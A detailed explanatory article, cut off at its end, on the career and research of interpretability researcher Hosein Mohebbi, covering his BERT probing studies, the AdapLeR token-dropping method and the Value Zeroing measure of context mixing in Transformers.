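# Hosein Mohebbi: career and research, from NLP in Iran to interpretability at Tilburg

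## Who is Hosein Mohebbi, and what has his career been?

Hosein Mohebbi is an Iranian computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. He studies models of written and spoken language. His best-known work is Value Zeroing, a method that measures how much each word in a sentence contributes to a model's internal description of the other words. He published it in 2023 with three colleagues from Tilburg and Amsterdam. He studied in Mashhad and Tehran and began a doctorate at Tilburg University in the Netherlands in November 2021. By mid-2026 he held posts at the University of Amsterdam and at Whispp, a Dutch company that turns whispered speech into a normal-sounding voice.

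Language models compute with millions or billions of numbers that are set automatically during training, so even their builders cannot tell directly from them why a sentence led to a particular output. Mohebbi writes on his site that he treats such models "as mathematical functions" and wants methods that "faithfully elucidate the interplay and flow of information" inside them. This aim is technical, and he takes no position on AI risk or regulation on his site or in his CV. The CV, compiled during his doctorate, lists eight papers, all with co-authors, and he is first author of four.

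### Mashhad and Tehran

Mohebbi earned his bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Ferdowsi University of Mashhad, where he studied from 2014 to 2019. Under his supervisor, Ahad Harati, he was a member of Nexus, a team in the simulation league of the robotics competition RoboCup. In the two-dimensional version of that league, two teams of eleven programs play soccer on a virtual pitch. Each program controls one player and decides from partial information whether to pass, dribble or shoot. For his bachelor's thesis, Mohebbi tried to improve those decisions with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. His CV lists first place at the Portuguese open in Coimbra and second at IranOpen, both in April 2017, and fifth at the Asia-Pacific competition on Kish Island in December 2018.

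He turned to language during his master's degree in artificial intelligence and robotics at Iran University of Science and Technology in Tehran (2019–2021). He worked there with Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. His thesis was titled "Interpretability and Transferability of Linguistic Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models". He mainly studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and researchers then used for almost every language task. In two 2021 papers, he and his co-authors examined what BERT and related models encode about grammar and where they encode it. In a third paper, in 2022, they used interpretability to make such a model run faster. Two of his co-authors from that time, Mohsen Fayyaz and Ehsan Aghazadeh, were bachelor's students he helped supervise.

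### Inside a Transformer layer

The models in Mohebbi's published research, including BERT, are Transformers. A Transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and short frames of audio in speech. For each token the model holds a representation, a vector of several hundred numbers or more, which each layer revises in turn.

Within a layer, three learned matrices turn each token's representation x into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, the layer multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j that it has access to. A function called softmax then converts the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights, and the layer uses them to form a weighted sum of the value vectors:

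z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, with α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in each key vector. The queries and keys determine how much of one token's value vector passes to another token. In practice, a layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel and combines their results.

The layer then adds the combined result to the token's old representation through a residual connection, so the token keeps much of its earlier content. Next, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, with its own residual connection. Only attention moves information between tokens, but the later steps can amplify or obscure that information. A large attention weight is therefore weak evidence that one token changed another. Mohebbi's doctoral work is largely about context mixing, the process by which information from other tokens enters a token's representation at each layer,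 and how to measure it properly.

Two older families of methods, probing and attribution, come up throughout his papers. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on a model's representations to test whether they encode a given property, such as whether a noun is plural. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Some use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in the input, and others delete part of the input and run the model again. Researchers judge such explanations by their faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model used rather than what looks plausible to people. Faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no independent record of what the model used.

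### Tilburg and InDeep

Mohebbi moved to Tilburg's Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence as a PhD candidate in November 2021. His project was part of InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"), a consortium of researchers at the University of Amsterdam, Tilburg University, the University of Groningen, Radboud University and the Free University in Amsterdam. The Dutch research council, NWO, funds InDeep through its national research agenda from mid-2021 to mid-2026. InDeep puts the grant at 2 million euros, with in-kind contributions from partners such as the telecoms company KPN, Deloitte and the music service Chordify. The University of Groningen put it at 1.9 million in *NWA-ORC awarded 1.9 million euros to Dr Arianna Bisazza and consortium*.

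The consortium included these partners because it wanted to test whether interpretability is useful outside the laboratory. It planned, for example, to give meaningful feedback to people who search legal and medical documents by machine, and to adapt speech recognition to non-standard accents. Mohebbi's part was closer to fundamental research. Both he and InDeep's *PhD Students* page describe it as developing analysis methods for written and spoken language models.

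He had three supervisors, and InDeep's *Members* page sets out their interests:

- Afra Alishahi, at Tilburg, builds computational models of how people acquire language, and develops tools for analysing the linguistic representations in neural networks.
- Grzegorz Chrupała, also at Tilburg, models language learning from speech and vision together and studies the representations that emerge in the process.
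- Willem Zuidema, at the University of Amsterdam, who also goes by Jelle, leads the consortium. He came to neural networks from an interest in how the brain handles language. In 2016 he and his students introduced diagnostic classification, which is a form of probing.

Their work reflects this mix. Value Zeroing, published in early 2023, was a method for text models. By the end of that year, the same four people had applied it to speech in a paper on homophones that won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

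In early 2024 Mohebbi visited the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, where he worked with Ivan Titov, a professor of natural language processing. The visit lasted from January to April according to his CV, or to March according to his site. Titov and the three supervisors later co-authored a preprint with Mohebbi, released in October 2024, on separating, inside a speech model, what a speaker says from how it sounds.

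### Courses and tutorials

At Tilburg, Mohebbi taught Machine Learning with Chrupała and Methods for Responsible AI with Seyed Mostafa Kia in the winters of 2023 and 2024. He has co-organised InDeep's journal club since 2022. He also supervised a master's student, Hamidreza Amirzadeh, who was first author of a 2024 paper with Alishahi and Mohebbi on how language models use grammatical cues in context.

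Mohebbi has also taught two conference tutorials. On 21 March 2024 he taught a three-hour session in Malta at EACL, the European conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with Alishahi, Zuidema and two Amsterdam researchers, Jaap Jumelet and Michael Hanna. *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) began by criticizing the attribution methods then in common use. Gradients and deletion work on any neural network, but the presenters argued that such methods make no use of the Transformer's structure and can mislead researchers who apply them to one.

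Most of the session covered methods that do use that structure. According to InDeep's *Tools and Tutorials*, the presenters discussed ways to quantify context mixing between all pairs of tokens. They also discussed causal methods, which intervene on a model's components to find the subnetwork responsible for a task. Participants could work through InDeep's *Transformer-specific Interpretability* notebooks. There is a reasonable case for such methods, but they apply to fewer models. A technique built around value vectors, for example, cannot be used on a network without attention. The same group, joined by Sandro Pezzelle, later covered much of this material in six short videos on language models for a general audience.

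The second tutorial took place on 17 August 2025 in Rotterdam, at Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech technology. Its premise was that speech researchers had fallen behind their colleagues in text and vision in explaining their models, although speech models are just as opaque. Speech also poses its own difficulties, because a spoken word spans many short frames of audio instead of having its own token, and the boundaries between words are often unclear.

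Mohebbi organised InterpretingDL's *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025) with Chrupała, Zuidema, Martijn Bentum, Charlotte Pouw, Marianne de Heer Kloots, Tom Lentz and Gaofei Shen. The programme first covered methods for finding out what a model's representations contain, including probing and comparing the representations of different models, and then methods for scoring which parts of the input matter. Mohebbi lectured on context mixing. He went through the attention patterns of speech Transformers, explained why raw attention weights are a poor measure of context mixing, and showed how to extend the analysis beyond attention. He and Shen then led a practical walkthrough. Shen lectured on attribution, and the two had just published a paper that questioned how reliable attribution methods are for speech.

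### BlackboxNLP and its reproducibility track

Mohebbi has co-organised BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, since 2023. Alishahi helped run the first edition in 2018, when it was the first official venue for the subject, and Chrupała co-organised the first three. The ninth edition was scheduled for late October 2026 in Budapest, alongside EMNLP, with Mohebbi among its eight organisers.

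That year the organisers added a special track for papers that repeat established interpretability results and test how well they hold up. They did so out of a concern described a few months earlier in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

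Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI. Probing, attribution and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. If a probe finds grammar in a random network, finding it in a trained one is much less impressive. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives.

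BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* asked for much the same in practical terms: random baselines, reported effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. Papers could be up to six pages long. The organisers acknowledged that this kind of work is hard to publish elsewhere. They also ran a reproducibility challenge, in which participants took a published paper and strengthened its baselines, removed parts of its method to see which mattered, tried it on new models or tasks, or changed its measure of success. The organisers welcomed negative results and presented the challenge as a way to enrich earlier work, not attack it.

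The whole group chose the track, so it is weak evidence of Mohebbi's personal opinions. But it is relevant to his research, because he has published work using probing, attribution and context mixing, and a check against random networks is as relevant to his results as to anyone else's.

### Present posts

The same call is the best evidence of Mohebbi's current work. The version available in July 2026 lists him as "AI Researcher at Whispp & Postdoc at University of Amsterdam". BlackboxNLP's own site still listed him as a PhD candidate at Tilburg in April. His personal site still listed him as a final-year PhD candidate in June 2026, but its latest news item dates from December 2024, so it is probably out of date. Web searches turned up no second source for the two posts and no start date for either.

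It is less clear whether Mohebbi has finished his doctorate. His CV gave 2025 as the expected end date, and his Interspeech biography for the August 2025 tutorial described him as being in his final year. The searches found no thesis, thesis title or defence date. According to InDeep's *Events* page, Gabriele Sarti, at Groningen, was the first of the consortium's PhD candidates to defend, on 11 December 2025. As of August 2026, the page listed no defence by Mohebbi. He has probably defended or at least submitted his thesis, because a postdoc normally follows a doctorate, but Dutch universities sometimes appoint postdocs before the defence ceremony.

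Whispp is a company in Leiden. Its founder, Joris Castermans, stutters, and he got the idea from reading that people who stutter often do so less when they whisper. Leiden University (2021) described an early prototype in which the user whispers into an app and the person at the other end hears the user's normal voice. The company also serves people who have lost their voice but can still articulate to some degree. GSMA's *Giving More People a Voice* (2024) contrasts this with other companies, which mainly offer speech recognition, or communication aids for people with no voice or very poor articulation.

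The technical difficulty is speed. Converting speech to text and then reading the text aloud would add a delay and lose much of the speaker's expression. Whispp's software converts audio directly to audio on the user's own device. In a six-week pilot with the chip maker Qualcomm, thirty people in nine countries used it for everyday calls on laptops. According to the account Whispp supplied for 3BL Media's *How Whispp and Qualcomm Brought Voice Reconstruction AI to Snapdragon X Elite*, processing took about 48 to 50 milliseconds on the laptop's dedicated AI chip, and the battery lasted about 310 minutes, compared with 130 when the software ran on the ordinary processor. The company's figures don't measure how well listeners understood the result. On 2 December 2026, Whispp (2026) announced WhisppWAVE, a version for phones, computers and wearable devices.

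The BlackboxNLP call gives Mohebbi's title at Whispp but not his duties. The closest thing to a public statement of his recent interests is an abstract in Utrecht NLP Hub's *NLP@U period-2 meeting* (2025) for a talk scheduled in Utrecht on 29 January 2026. The subject was "actionable interpretability", which he explained as turning what researchers learn about models into something useful. He proposed two case studies from speech. The first was about whether the linguistic content in a speech model can be separated from the acoustic features a task needs, so that people can control the model better. The second was about whether a speech recogniser can merge neighbouring audio frames as it runs to reduce computation. The abstract does not mention Whispp, but both have an obvious use for a company that rebuilds voices in real time on a laptop.

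## What did his research in Iran show about BERT?

When Mohebbi was a master's student, researchers usually studied BERT to find out what language models learn about language. BERT is an encoder-only model, which builds representations of text but does not generate it. The version he and his co-authors used has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Google trained it largely by having it fill in words hidden from sentences. By 2021, probing had roughly mapped what the layers encode, with surface features such as word position near the bottom, grammar in the middle and meaning spread throughout. The three papers Mohebbi wrote with Pilehvar and fellow students start from these findings.

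### Which tokens carry the information

A probe for a property of a whole sentence usually receives one vector per sentence. Its accuracy shows that a layer encodes the property, but not which tokens carry it. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) combined probing with attribution to identify those tokens. Mohebbi and Ali Modarressi contributed equally to the paper.

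They took their tasks from SentEval, a benchmark with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each property. For every layer, they averaged the representations of the tokens in a sentence and trained a probe on the average. They then gave each token i a saliency score:

score(i) = (∂y_c / ∂h_avg) · h_i

Here y_c is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct answer, h_avg is the averaged vector and h_i is the token's representation. The gradient is the direction in which moving the average raises that probability fastest. It is the same for every token in the sentence, so a token scores high if its vector has a large component in that direction.

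The probe for sentence length lost the most accuracy. Its estimate, rounded to a whole number, was right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. BERT adds a code for each token's position to the input, and this signal fades in the higher layers. In those layers, the full stop and the separator token at the end of the input had the highest scores, which makes sense because the position of the last token almost gives the length of the sentence. Plots also showed that in the last layers, the representations of the full stop and the separator still formed a pattern by position, while those of "the" and "and" did not.

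By contrast, probes for whether the object is singular or plural, and whether the main verb is present or past, were right at least 82% of the time in every layer. Articles and word endings received high scores. BERT's tokenizer splits words that are missing from its vocabulary into pieces, and the piece "##s" can end either a plural noun or a present-tense verb. Both uses enter the model as the same token, but after the first few layers their representations separate into two clusters. The verbs "does" and "works" appear in the present-tense cluster, and the nouns "men" and "children" in the plural one, although none of these four words is tokenized with "##s".

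In another task, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had changed places. Its accuracy rose from 57% in the first layer to 91% in the seventh, and the swapped words had much higher saliency scores than in the original sentence. Mohebbi and his co-authors also compared each token's representation before and after the swap, without a probe, and found that the swapped words' representations changed most. Some of this change is expected because a swapped word also receives a new position code.

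Their test with whole clauses is better evidence. Swapping the clauses of "the glass broke and i cut myself" leaves the sentence grammatical but makes the order of events odd. Probe accuracy on this test rose from 55% in the first layer to 76% in the ninth. Although the swap moves most words to new positions, their representations hardly changed, while that of the "and" or "but" between the clauses changed much more.

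Mohebbi and colleagues checked whether the probes had learned the tasks by themselves. They retrained them on a tenth of the data and got similar token scores, with average correlations between 0.60 and 0.84 depending on the task. They did not repeat the analysis on a BERT with random weights, which would have been a stronger check. They left out a task on whether the subject is singular or plural because many of its labels were wrong. For example, "Zeus" was labeled plural, apparently because the name ends in "s". They also tried RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but published only BERT's results because the patterns were very similar.

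Probing can find information that a model doesn't use, so BERT may not use these clusters for anything. The paper left that question to future work. A post on Mohebbi's site, *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, adds that the findings might depend on how the tokenizer splits words, which is a real possibility for "##s".

Mohebbi's later Value Zeroing paper, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), found gradient-based scores unreliable for analysing single layers. This gives some reason for caution about gradients, but it does not directly overturn the 2021 results, because the later paper computed gradients from BERT's own output rather than from a probe attached to the layer.

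### Where other models hold linguistic knowledge

Most probing studies covered only BERT, on the presumption that related models would be similar. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) tested this presumption on two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA. Mohsen Fayyaz and Ehsan Aghazadeh shared first authorship, and Mohebbi was fourth of five authors. All three models have 12 layers but are trained differently. XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that a second network has replaced.

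Fayyaz and his co-authors first had to deal with a flaw in a common method, in which researchers trained one probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and took a large weight as a sign that the layer held the information. But the vectors in different layers can differ greatly in length. In XLNet, those in the input layer are far shorter than the rest, so the probe needs a large weight there just to make them count. Fayyaz and his co-authors argued that another group might therefore have been wrong to conclude from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input layer for coreference (working out whether two expressions refer to the same thing).

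They used minimum description length probing instead. The method comes from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), and Mohebbi later visited Titov in Edinburgh. It treats probing as a problem of sending data. Alice has representations with a label for each, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With N labels of K possible kinds, she needs N log₂ K bits if the representations don't help predict the labels. If they encode the property, a probe can predict the labels, and a label to which the probe assigns a high probability takes very few bits to send.

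Bob needs the probe as well, which adds to the cost. In the version that Fayyaz and his co-authors used, Alice gets around this by sending the labels in growing blocks. She sends the first block in full. Then she and Bob each train the same probe on everything sent so far, and she uses it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. L is small only if the probe learns well from few examples. The final score is the compression, N log₂ K / L, which is 1 if the probe does no better than random guessing.

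One of Voita and Titov's experiments shows why this is better than accuracy. They trained one probe to predict real parts of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, and another to predict tags assigned to words at random. The random tags gave the higher accuracy, 96.3% against 93.7%, because the probe could memorise them. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones.

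Fayyaz and his co-authors applied the method to every layer of the three models on five tasks. The table gives the highest compression for each task and the layer where it occurred, counting the input layer as layer 0.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 15.25 (layer 8) | 14.13 (layer 6) | 16.15 (layer 8) |
| Named entities | 16.87 (layer 9) | 15.46 (layer 4) | 16.88 (layer 6) |
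| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 13.94 (layer 7) | 13.32 (layer 4) | 14.44 (layer 7) |
| Coreference | 4.58 (layer 9) | 3.97 (layer 9) | 5.88 (layer 10) |
| Relations between nouns | 3.04 (layer 9) | 2.97 (layer 10) | 3.37 (layer 8) |

ELECTRA did best on every task, though only barely on named entities. To compare where the models hold linguistic knowledge, the team calculated a centre of gravity for each one, the average layer number weighted by compression. They concluded that XLNet holds this knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. To explain this, they hypothesised that the last layers of BERT and XLNet must turn context-rich representations back into particular words, while ELECTRA only has to judge whether a word fits, which requires context through the last layer.

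The layer scores support a weaker version of this. For coreference, the centres are at about layer 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.8 for ELECTRA, which is the right order, but the gaps are less than one layer. The peaks fit this order less well. ELECTRA's peak for named entities comes three layers before BERT's, and XLNet's peak for relations is the latest of the three.

The models differed much more clearly after the team fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the last layer, compression for grammatical dependencies fell from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet, but only from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT and from 13.62 to 11.98 in ELECTRA. XLNet still did better than BERT at the new task, so losing grammatical information did not hurt it there.

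Later papers mostly adopted the method. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses the same kind of probing to test Value Zeroing and cites Fayyaz and colleagues for that choice. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), which Mohebbi did not co-author, introduced an attribution method that combines attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply. It cites the finding about vector lengths as a further reason not to trust attention weights alone.

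### Dropping tokens to save computation

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar ended their token-level paper with a plan to use token importance to make models more efficient. They carried it out in *AdapLeR* (Modarressi, Mohebbi and Pilehvar, 2022). BERT normally processes every token in all 12 layers, but AdapLeR (Adaptive Length Reduction) removes less important tokens as the input passes through the layers. Mohebbi and Modarressi again contributed equally, and Mohebbi did his part as a master's student.

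The obvious way to pick them is by saliency, but computing a gradient requires an extra backward pass through the model, which would cancel the savings. The team therefore trained a small network for each layer, a contribution predictor, to estimate the saliency scores directly from the representations. The process has three stages:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Compute the saliency of every input token, averaged over the three best saved versions of the fine-tuned model.
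3. Train a new copy of BERT together with the predictors, so that it learns the task and the predictors learn to match the saliencies.

A predictor's scores for the tokens in a text add up to one, so the average score in a text of n tokens is 1/n. Each layer drops tokens that score below a threshold of η/n, where η is a number between 0 and 1 learned in training. If a text has 20 tokens and η is 0.5, the threshold is 0.025. A higher η removes more tokens and saves more computation.

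The team used soft removal during training because the gradient could not register the effect of deleting a token outright. A token below the threshold stays in place, but the layer adds a negative number to its attention scores, so that other tokens take less from it. This penalty is larger the further the token is below the threshold, and it grows steeply after each pass through the training data until it amounts to deletion. The thresholds have their own training objective, which balances accuracy against the number of tokens kept. The team kept this objective out of the predictors' training so that pressure to shorten the text would not distort the predictors' scores.

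When the finished model runs, it actually deletes tokens. Each layer's predictor scores the tokens, and only those that score above the threshold go on to the next layer. The classification token at the start of the input always stays, whatever its score, because the final decision depends on it.

The savings varied enormously across eight datasets. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for MRPC, which uses the F1 score.

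| Dataset | Task | BERT | AdapLeR | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Topic | 99.3 | 98.9 | 22.23x |
| AG's News | Topic | 94.4 | 92.5 | 17.10x |
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 68.3 | 68.6 | 4.73x |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 93.8 | 91.7 | 3.21x |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 92.7 | 92.3 | 1.49x |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 90.3 | 89.3 | 1.47x |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.2 | 82.9 | 1.42x |
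| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 87.5 | 87.6 | 1.27x |

The spread depends more on the nature of the task than on text length, since texts in AG's News and MRPC both average 53 tokens. A model can identify a news story's topic from a single word such as "soccer", but it needs most of the words in two sentences to tell whether they are paraphrases.

AdapLeR was faster on every task than two other methods that drop tokens. Modarressi and colleagues write that it beat the other techniques on speed in every task, but DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, was faster on the last four datasets in the table. DistilBERT was twice as fast as BERT on all eight datasets, and on those four it scored at most 1.2 points lower than AdapLeR, and slightly higher on MRPC. On IMDB, the token-dropping method TR-BERT had an accuracy of 93.2% with a speedup of 2.90x, arguably a better trade-off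 than AdapLeR's.

The speedups are also measured in arithmetic operations rather than seconds. AdapLeR removes different tokens from each text, so it has to process texts one at a time. That suits a device serving one user, but a server that normally handles many texts together would probably gain much less.

The team also tested whether saliency was a good way to choose which words to keep, using ERASER, a benchmark in which people have highlighted the words that justify each answer. When they trained BERT on only the highlighted words of film reviews, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.7%. When they used saliency to choose the same number of words, accuracy was 92.3%. With attention weights, which earlier token-dropping methods had relied on, it was 78.5% or 70.3%, depending on how they added up the weights. The gap was smaller on a reading-comprehension task, where accuracy was 66.4% with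 saliency and 63.7% with the better attention method.

Judged by the human highlights, the contribution predictors kept fewer irrelevant words than either saliency or attention, but saliency ranked the highlighted words better. Agreement with the highlights does not make a method faithful to the model. The training experiment is more useful evidence because it shows that the words chosen by saliency hold more of what a classifier needs.

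Mohebbi has since returned to the idea. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* suggests Value Zeroing as another way to choose which tokens to remove, and his proposal to merge neighbouring audio frames has the same aim.

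## How does Value Zeroing measure context mixing, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Many studies of BERT relied directly on attention weights to measure context mixing, an obvious choice because the weights already give one number for each pair of tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the paper that introduced Value Zeroing, explains that this is risky because BERT often puts much of its attention on uninformative tokens, and because other groups had found that removing or changing attention weights can leave a model's performance unchanged or even improve it.

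### What earlier scores left out

Zuidema, one of the paper's authors, had already worked on this problem with Samira Abnar. In 2020 they proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input. They assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each layer's output. In the paper with Mohebbi, he and his co-authors call this assumption unjustified.

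In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and his colleagues multiplied each value vector by its attention weight and measured the length of the result, so that a large weight on a short vector counts for little. This matters in BERT, which tends to combine large weights with short vectors for frequent words. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) added the residual connection and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, to the analysis, but left the feed-forward network for future work. Two scores from 2022, GlobEnc and ALTI, also left out the feed-forward network, although it holds most of a layer's parameters.

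### The procedure

Value Zeroing includes the whole layer by running it with and without one token's contribution:

1. Run the layer normally and store the output representation of every token.
2. Set the value vector of token j to zero in every attention head, keep the attention weights as they were, and compute the outputs again.
3. Measure how far the output of each token i has moved.
4. Repeat this for every token j.

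The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

C_ij = 1 − cos(y_i, y_i^¬j)

Here y_i is the normal output for token i, and y_i^¬j is the output when token j's value vector is set to zero. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For a sentence of n tokens, each layer yields an n-by-n table. Mohebbi and his co-authors then rescale each row to add up to 1 so that it can be compared with other scores.

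Value Zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed and removes only the content that token j passes on. Token j also keeps its own representation, because the residual connection stays intact. Deleting token j from the layer's input would be simpler, but it would also change the attention weights, because the layer computes queries and keys from that input. Suppose a film review contains the words "great" and "liked". Without "great", a model might attend more to "liked" and make the same prediction, which would wrongly suggest that "great" had not affected the original prediction.

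An example with invented numbers shows how the result can differ from attention. It has two dimensions and leaves out normalization and the feed-forward network. The target token starts at (1, 0) and attends to a cue word with weight 0.2 and a filler word with weight 0.8. Its normal output is (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) + 0.8 × (0.1, 0) = (1.08, 1).

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Output without it | Cosine distance |
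|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.2 | (0, 5) | (1.08, 0) | about 0.266 |
| Filler | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (1, 1) | about 0.0007 |

The filler gets four times as much attention as the cue, but removing the cue moves the output over 300 times as far as removing the filler. Kobayashi's 2020 score would also be higher for the cue here, at 1 compared with 0.08 for the filler. Value Zeroing and Kobayashi's score can disagree in a real layer, where later steps change the result.

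They can also disagree because cosine distance ignores length. If the cue's value vector were (5, 0), it would nearly double the length of the target's output without changing its direction, and Value Zeroing would give the cue a score of zero. This is less of a problem in BERT because normalization removes most differences in length. Mohebbi and his co-authors also tried Euclidean distance and a rank-based distance and found the same pattern.

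A more general objection is that a zero vector isn't necessarily neutral. A layer rarely if ever receives one in normal use, so some of the measured change could come from the input being unusual.

### Three tests on grammar

The team needed sentences in which it is clear which word a model should rely on. They took them from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The cue word is "pictures", and "Martha" is a distraction. They collected 4,276 sentences, all testing number agreement, and used half for fine-tuning and the rest for evaluation. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after.

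They first measured how much of each score went to the cue word when BERT updated the hidden word's representation. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context mixing scores did, and raw attention did worse than random numbers. The results were similar for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The 2021 score from Kobayashi and his colleagues made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue. One likely reason is that this score counts the residual connection, so most of the total goes to the hidden word itself, leaving little for the cue. But Value Zeroing also did better on a measure that depends only on the tokens' ranking.

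The other two tests used rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. In one, the team trained minimum description length probes to tell from the hidden word's representation whether the cue was singular or plural. They then checked whether the probes did well in the same layers where a score favoured the cue. In the other, they blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. They compared these drops with each score after combining the score across layers by rollout.

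| Score | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blanking, pre-trained | Blanking, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention with vector length (2020) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same with residual and normalization (2021) | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

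Value Zeroing has the highest correlation in every column, but the probing result is weaker than it looks. With only 12 layers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which includes the simpler 2020 score's 0.52. Probe performance also rose steadily with depth, so any score that did the same would correlate perfectly with it, whether or not that score measured context mixing.

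Gradient-based scores had correlations between −0.77 and −1.00 on this test, which is why the team distrusts them for single layers. But those gradients measure how much the final answer depends on the cue's own representation at a given layer, which is different from context mixing. That dependence should fall once attention has copied the cue's number into the hidden word's representation, so a falling score would be expected even if the gradients are accurate.

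The blanking test is the most direct check of faithfulness. Value Zeroing does better on it than its rivals, but its correlations are modest, at 0.26 and 0.31, and leave most of the ranking unexplained. The test itself might account for part of the shortfall. The team combined layers with rollout, whose central assumption they had criticized. Blanking a word also changes the attention weights, which is why they had rejected deletion as a basis for studying context mixing. Blanking is still a reasonable way to find out which words matter to the whole model, but it doesn't cleanly measure what any one layer does.

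### Judging methods without a ground truth

Mohebbi and his co-authors acknowledge that their evaluation isn't definitive because there is no gold standard for context mixing. Several earlier studies had judged context mixing scores by how well they agreed with gradients. The team objects that gradient methods often disagree with each other, and proposes instead using controlled tasks for which researchers have strong expectations about what the model needs.

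This is a good proposal for number agreement. A model that gets 96% of these sentences right must get the information from the cue. But it may not use the cue in every layer, and the information may not travel directly. BERT could copy the number of "pictures" into a neighbouring word in one layer and pass it on from there in the next. A faithful score would then give the cue a low value in the second layer, and the alignment test would penalise the score. The blanking test partly makes up for this because it doesn't assume which word matters.

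### Does BERT mostly preserve or mix?

Kobayashi and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about BERT in 2021. For each token, they split the attention block's output into the part that came from other tokens and the part that came from the token itself, and measured the length of each. Their mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. Counting only attention weights gives an average ratio of 97.1% in BERT's base version. Including vector lengths and the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and adding normalization lowers it to 18.8%. They inferred that BERT mostly preserves each token's representation, and that this could explain why other researchers had been able to discard learned attention patterns with little loss in performance.

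Mohebbi and his co-authors reply that the residual connection dominates this ratio, and that after the first layer it carries a representation already mixed with context rather than the original word. Preserving that representation therefore also preserves earlier mixing. A rough calculation supports their argument. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of a token's representation and took 19% from other tokens, only about 8% of the final representation would come directly from the original token.

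However, this doesn't refute the low ratio, which measures how much each attention block adds. Value Zeroing's rows are rescaled to add up to one, so they show where the added information comes from but not how much there is. Mohebbi's tests also used only hidden words, while Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over ordinary Wikipedia text, where most words are visible to BERT and their representations need little change. For hidden words, Kobayashi and colleagues found more mixing in the middle and deep layers, at 19–30% compared with 15–20% overall. BERT can preserve most of a representation in each layer and still depend heavily on context by the end.

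### Several cues at once

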